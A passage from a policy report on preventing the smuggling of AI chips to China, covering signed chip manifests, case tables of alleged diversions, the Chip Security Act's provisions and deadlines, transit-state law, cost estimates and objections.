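An owner can also transfer control of chips by selling the company that holds them. The servers stay where they are and the registry still shows the same company, but someone else now controls the chips. To catch this, the registry would need to record who owns each company that holds chips and require an update when the owner changes.

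Remote use does not require anyone to move or sell hardware. A customer in China can rent time on servers in Malaysia over the internet while every chip stays at its licensed site. A Chinese company can also send staff abroad to use servers there. In 2025, Malaysia looked into reports that a Chinese company in the country was using Nvidia servers to develop AI, but found no evidence of illicit trade in chips. Even a perfect border check would not detect such use, because no chips have to leave the country.

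A chip count sets an upper limit on how much computing power a site can rent out. If the 240 chips in the example were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 3.8 million. That is less than a third of the 12 million threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule, so the Indonesian operator could rent every chip to Chinese companies without that site reaching it. For a larger site, the regulator would need customer contracts or usage records to find out who was using the chips.

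### Chips taken out of servers

Most of these cases involved complete servers, which are heavy and hard to hide, but the chips are much easier to move. Five B200 modules, at under four kilograms each, would fit within a passenger's baggage allowance. If a $400,000 server contains eight modules, five could be worth up to $250,000. Baggage does not go through the cargo checks, and nobody would ask the passenger for a manifest.

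To use the modules, the buyer would need a matching baseboard and cooling. A repair business in China might have both. This route seems practical for dozens of chips or perhaps a few hundred, but it would be a slow way to move the 10,200 in the estimate for spring 2025.

If someone removed modules before a border inspection, a powered test of the server would show that they were missing. If the modules were removed at the data centre, location checks would show that those chips had stopped responding, although the operator could claim they had been swapped out for repair.

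### Cases against checks

In the table, "pass" means a check would probably have found nothing wrong. The software checks cover the manifest, licence and registry. All entries assume that the scheme existed at the time and that the allegations are correct.

| Case | Status in December 2026 | Software checks | Chip test | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: delivery to Company-1 | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, Chang and Shao charged | Pass | Pass | A check of the buyer's data centre and power supply |
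| Super Micro: unmarked boxes to China | As above | Not run without a manifest | Only if officers open a box | Chips that never answer from the buyer's site |
| Super Micro: dummy servers in the warehouse | As above | Pass, since the labels match | Fail | Trying to start one |
| Kuala Lumpur: 72 and 30 servers | Under investigation | Not run without a manifest | Could identify chips after seizure | Physical inspection, which found both loads |
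| Hao Global: chips sent as "adapters" | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty | Not run without a manifest | Would expose the false brand, if officers open a box | A registry of domestic sales |
| EarthMade: servers to Malaysia | Lui charged | Pass | Pass | Payments from shipping companies |
| Tampa: 400 A100s | Charges filed | Pass if the false papers agree | No test available | The exporter's line of business |
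| Tampa: 50 H200s | Charges filed | Pass if the false papers agree | Pass | The exporter's line of business |
| Singapore: 917 servers | Five people and four companies charged | Pass | Pass | A check of the real end user |
| Megaspeed subsidiary: possible re-export from Malaysia | Under investigation | Pass on import | Pass on import | Location checks and visits to the data centre |

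## Legal authority, cost and objections

Under existing law, BIS could probably order exporters to use signed manifests. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on dual-use exports, lets the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, attach conditions to licences and demand information from US and foreign companies. It also lets the department require identification of controlled goods, where feasible, to help enforcement. No court appears to have decided whether this last power covers a list of chip keys, but the wording fits well.

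### What BIS can already order

The quickest way to require manifests is through a licence condition. In the example, BIS could license the 240 chips on the condition that the builder signs a manifest, sends it to customs in all three countries and reports the chips' arrival. This needs no new rule, so BIS could try it with a few exporters first. A company that broke the condition could lose its licence, pay a fine or lose access to American goods.

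Licence conditions apply only to sales that need a licence. For sales exempt under the November 2026 rule, BIS could make a manifest part of the reports that exporters must file. To cover everyone else, it would have to write a general rule. The 2018 Act exempts export control rules from the usual public comment period, so BIS could act quickly, but it would be unwise to rush an untried border test.

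Changing the export filing involves more agencies, because the Census Bureau writes the filing regulations and the Departments of State and Homeland Security have to agree to changes. The filing would need only two new fields, for the manifest number and the root of its hash tree. These would not help with the example consignment, which generates no US filing. US law also generally keeps filings confidential unless Commerce finds that disclosure is in the national interest, so foreign customs services should get the manifest from the exporter.

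BIS's authority to order a chip maker to write new firmware, which officers would need for a simpler identity test, is less clear. Funding a registry would also be difficult, because the 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge for processing licence applications. Congress would have to provide the money or change the law.

### The Chip Security Act on 8 December 2026

The Chip Security Act would settle some of these doubts, but it had not become law by 8 December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip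 Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that its more than 4,000 pages include new requirements for companies to track their chips. The House could vote that week, but the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill.

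The Act's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a full version of it for the defence bill on 28 June (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Negotiators may have changed it since. A former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld said the negotiators had softened another of the chip measures.

### Would a manifest count as a "chip security mechanism"?

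Under the June text, Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds.

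The definition is very broad. It covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and gives four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks by signal delay
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

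A signed manifest would have to fall under the last option. It would probably fail on its own because it cannot rule out a later resale. Combining it with site audits would make the case much stronger, because the auditors would have an independent list of keys.

Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could therefore ask for manifests only on routes through Southeast Asia, or accept written statements from a large American cloud company. Written statements are cheap, but they rely on the company's word.

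Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". A host who knows the date can move evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is practical rather than legal, and the Super Micro allegations support it. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring short notice and a random sample.

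### Powers to keep records and demand information

The clause on records would help a manifest scheme most. It lets Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of each product's location and current end user. Commerce could also demand the information it needs for that record from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer.

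Huizenga's text gives "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms" as an example of what Commerce could ask for. If Commerce adopted an identity test, that information would presumably include the hash of each chip's public key. Nvidia could supply the keys, the server builder the packing list, and the exporter the buyer's name. The text does not list repair centres or recyclers, although a registry needs their reports too.

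The record is optional, which Rehman considers a mistake. Without some kind of registry, a smuggler can present the same manifest twice, so a manifest scheme would need Commerce to use this power. Even a compulsory record would be of limited use if it consisted of quarterly spreadsheets that customs officers could not search.

The Act does not direct Commerce to apply the Act's requirements to chips inside the United States. A sale like the one from North Carolina to Hao Global in Texas would therefore probably not enter the record until the chips left the country. BIS would have to rely on its older powers to ask about such sales.

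### The limit on hardware changes

The June text lists things that the Act does not direct Commerce to do. These include mandating a location mechanism "that requires physical changes to hardware" and requiring anything that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch (a way to disable the chip remotely) or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area).

The hardware limit would rule out a compulsory radio in the chip's package, at least under this Act. It shouldn't affect a manifest, because the limit concerns location and a manifest depends on identity. Another reason is that the H100 and B200 already contain the keys, so an easier test may need only new firmware. Older chips such as the A100 still couldn't be tested.

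The strictness of the limit is also debatable. Saying that the Act does not "direct" Commerce to do something removes a duty, but does not clearly forbid Commerce from doing it under another law. If Commerce tried, chip makers would probably argue that the limit does forbid it.

### The deadlines

The dates in the last column assume, for illustration, that the president signs the bill on 20 December 2026.

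| Step in the June text | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms and their costs | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms required, if Commerce chooses | 2 more years | December 2030 |

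According to Rehman, the May 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms and one year for the assessment of stronger ones. Rehman suspects that industry pressure led to the later change in these deadlines. The text became weaker again between March and June 2026. The March version required companies to use mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", and the final rule had to make them report chips they could not account for. In the June version, the requirement only had to be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, and the final rule "may" include the reporting duty.

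The first mechanisms must also use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Checking signatures and seals should qualify. Testing GPU keys at the border might not, since no customs service has tried it. If it doesn't, it would have to wait for the second stage, when Commerce must study traceability over a product's life and estimate what it would cost smugglers to defeat each method at scale. Commerce could use the results of a 2027 trial in that study.

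Commerce can also waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. It must find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that its other powers have not dealt adequately with competing foreign chips. All three findings are required, so a complaint about cost alone should not justify a waiver.

### What a transit state would need

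A US licence condition does not give Malaysian officers the power to hold a crate. Malaysia would need its own legal basis for that, and its permit system for chips in transit is a good start. The ministry might be able to add a manifest to the documents it requires with each permit application. To hold every undocumented chip, Malaysia would probably need at least a new directive, since the current one may not cover every shipment.

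World trade law also limits what Malaysia can do. Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade protects goods in transit from "unnecessary delays or restrictions", except where traders fail to comply with customs law. It forbids distinctions based on the goods' origin or destination, so a rule for all chips above a technical limit would be easier to defend than one for American chips only. Malaysia could invoke the agreement's security exception, but it might not want to argue publicly that AI servers bound for China threaten its security.

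Officers would also need access to data. The exporter can send them the manifest directly, but only BIS can confirm that a licence is still valid or that an exemption applies. A written agreement should set a deadline for BIS to answer queries and specify whether Malaysia may use the answers in court. Some countries require companies to keep certain data within their borders, and the June text would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply there. A national registry that answers individual queries would suit such countries better than a database in Washington.

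The hardest problem is giving Malaysia a reason to carry out the inspections. It would pay for them and annoy shippers, while most of the security benefit would go to the United States. If Malaysia acted alone, freight companies could also move their cargo to another hub, so the main hubs in the region would have to start at about the same time.

The best thing Washington can offer is easier access to chips. BIS could relax its November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, or for another affected country, if customs there checked manifests reliably. The original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) envisaged "streamlined and larger shipments" to partners if security mechanisms helped detect smuggling. The June text asks Commerce to recommend such changes but doesn't guarantee any. Washington could also pay for test benches through the State Department's Export Control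 and Related Border Security programme, which has long funded training and equipment for foreign customs services.

### How China and other buyers might respond

China has already objected to the idea of tracking chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 and cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials could raise the same objection to a manifest, even though it adds nothing to the chip and only uses a key that has been there since manufacture.

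The difficulty with licensed sales to China would be confirming that the chips arrived. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval. Beijing could use the law to stop ByteDance or Tencent from reporting to a BIS registry. The checks before export would still work, because they take place in an American laboratory.

Beijing could also put pressure on transit states. In October 2025 it announced licence rules for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them the following month. A country that holds cargo for Washington might receive a similar request from Beijing. This is another reason for Malaysia to write its manifest rule as Malaysian law with its own technical limits.

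Smugglers would look for airports that don't ask for manifests, or rely more on false descriptions. Their profits may also rise, because a stricter ban usually raises the price of smuggled goods. The defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to the former official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld.

Buyers elsewhere have less reason to object. A data-centre operator in Indonesia might welcome a signed list, since it would help show an insurer or later buyer that the chips are genuine. Governments that want independence from American suppliers may still object, particularly if BIS alone controls the registry.

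### A rough cost per server

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for signed manifests, but figures for similar systems give a rough idea. The table uses CNAS's yearly figure for its registry and inspections, the highest yearly figure for landmark servers (as a high estimate for the online service that customs would query), and the low end of the blockchain estimate for factory software.

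The rest are assumptions: 50,000 eight-chip servers exported a year, 30 participating factories, and labour at $100 an hour per person. At $400,000 each, the servers would be worth $20 billion. The actual number exported is probably higher, which would lower the cost per server.

| Item | Working | Cost per server |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspection programme | $11 million ÷ 50,000 | $220 |
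| Online service for customs | $12.5 million ÷ 50,000 | $250 |
| Factory software, all charged to the first year | 30 × $100,000 ÷ 50,000 | $60 |
| Factory test of every server, with an auditor | 1.5 hours × 2 people × $100 | $300 |
| Seal checks in three countries | 3 × 5 minutes × $100 an hour | $25 |
| One bench test each in Malaysia and Indonesia for every 30 servers | 2 × 1.5 hours × 2 people × $100 ÷ 30 | $20 |
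| Total | | $875 |

That is about 0.2 percent of the price of a $400,000 server. If the scheme covered only 10,000 servers a year, the first three items would cost five times as much per server, and the total would be $2,995 per server, or 0.75 percent of the price. The direct cost would be a serious objection only if the estimate were far too low.

Testing costs are proportionally higher for small consignments. Two bench tests on a server that travels alone would cost $600 instead of $20. Customs can reduce the expense by testing only some consignments, which it would have to do anyway.

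The table leaves out test benches, customs devices, storage and damage. Damage could cost more than labour. If one bench test in 1,000 ruined a $400,000 server, the expected loss would be $400 per test, compared with $300 for the two people who carry it out. Customs should therefore start with very few bench tests and publish how many servers fail afterwards.

### Is it technically feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group for US chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

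Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, gives a different account. He says representatives of Nvidia, an SIA member, told him during technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, and he describes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's actions give it some support. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The two accounts could also both be true, since a measure that Nvidia can manage might be much harder for a smaller chip maker.

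The SIA objects mainly to tracking chips after delivery. Its objection hardly applies to signed lists, photographed seals and factory tests, which use established methods and need no new function in the chip. The border test, however, can fairly be called "untested". Foster's account does not show otherwise, because he was discussing the Act's measures, not a key test in a cargo shed.

### Customer lists and a central database

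Rivals could learn from a chip maker's manifests who its customers are and how much they buy. Selective disclosure can hide individual chip records, but customs still has to see the end user's name. Malaysia's permit form already requires that name, so for shipments in transit the manifest would mostly add chip identities and packing details. The June text would apply the 2018 Act's confidentiality rule, which generally keeps company information from the public unless Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. That rule does not bind foreign customs services, so the agreement with each country should include a similar one.

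Location tracking exposes more about a customer than a manifest does, because it reports on the customer's site for as long as the chips run, while a manifest describes only one journey. The difference shrinks if the registry also records every resale and repair, which it would have to do to catch most of the alleged smuggling schemes.

A database of valuable chips would attract spies and thieves. Splitting it into linked national registries would limit how much one break-in could reveal. Operators could also delete crate numbers soon after delivery, when only the server and chip records are useful. The registry would hold no secret keys, so a thief who copied all of it could not make a dummy server pass a chip test. Someone who could alter the registry would be more dangerous, because a false "arrived" status could hide a diversion.

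The June text directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops the stronger, second-stage mechanisms. Applying the same duty to the first record would be sensible.

### Delay to lawful trade

Delay is the only objection that applies more strongly to a border check than to location tracking, which never delays a shipment. AI chips lose value quickly, so a day in a warehouse costs the buyer roughly a day's income. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server earns 8 × 3 × 24 = $576 a day. If an inspection makes the 30 servers in the example miss a daily flight, the buyer loses about $17,280. By the estimate above, the whole scheme would cost $26,250 for the same consignment.

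A false alarm costs more, because a 48-hour hold would cost the buyer about $34,560. If officers test one server per consignment and 1 percent of servers carry an unrecorded repair, the average loss is only about $346 per inspected consignment, or $12 per server, but a buyer whose shipment is held still loses the full amount. Customs could reduce these losses by releasing the other crates while it investigates and by inspecting exporters with accurate records less often.

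### A push towards other chips

Some critics think further restrictions would damage the American chip industry. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the columnist Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to keep measures that would harm the industry out of the defence bill. These critics worry that foreign buyers would turn to Huawei or other suppliers, leaving the United States with less revenue and influence.

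An extra cost of 0.2 percent is unlikely to change many purchases when chips differ so much in speed and software, but distrust could. A buyer may accept an inspection at the airport and still refuse a chip that reports its location to a foreign government or that the government could shut down. A manifest does not track chips or disable them, and border checks would still work if an operator disconnected its servers from the internet.

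Buyers may still worry that manifests will lead to stricter controls. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in the new year, which would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, verified before a chip could connect. A complete registry of chip keys would make such a system easier to build. A government that wants foreign buyers to accept manifests could promise in the same rule to use the registry only for export control and criminal investigations, though a later government could change the rule.
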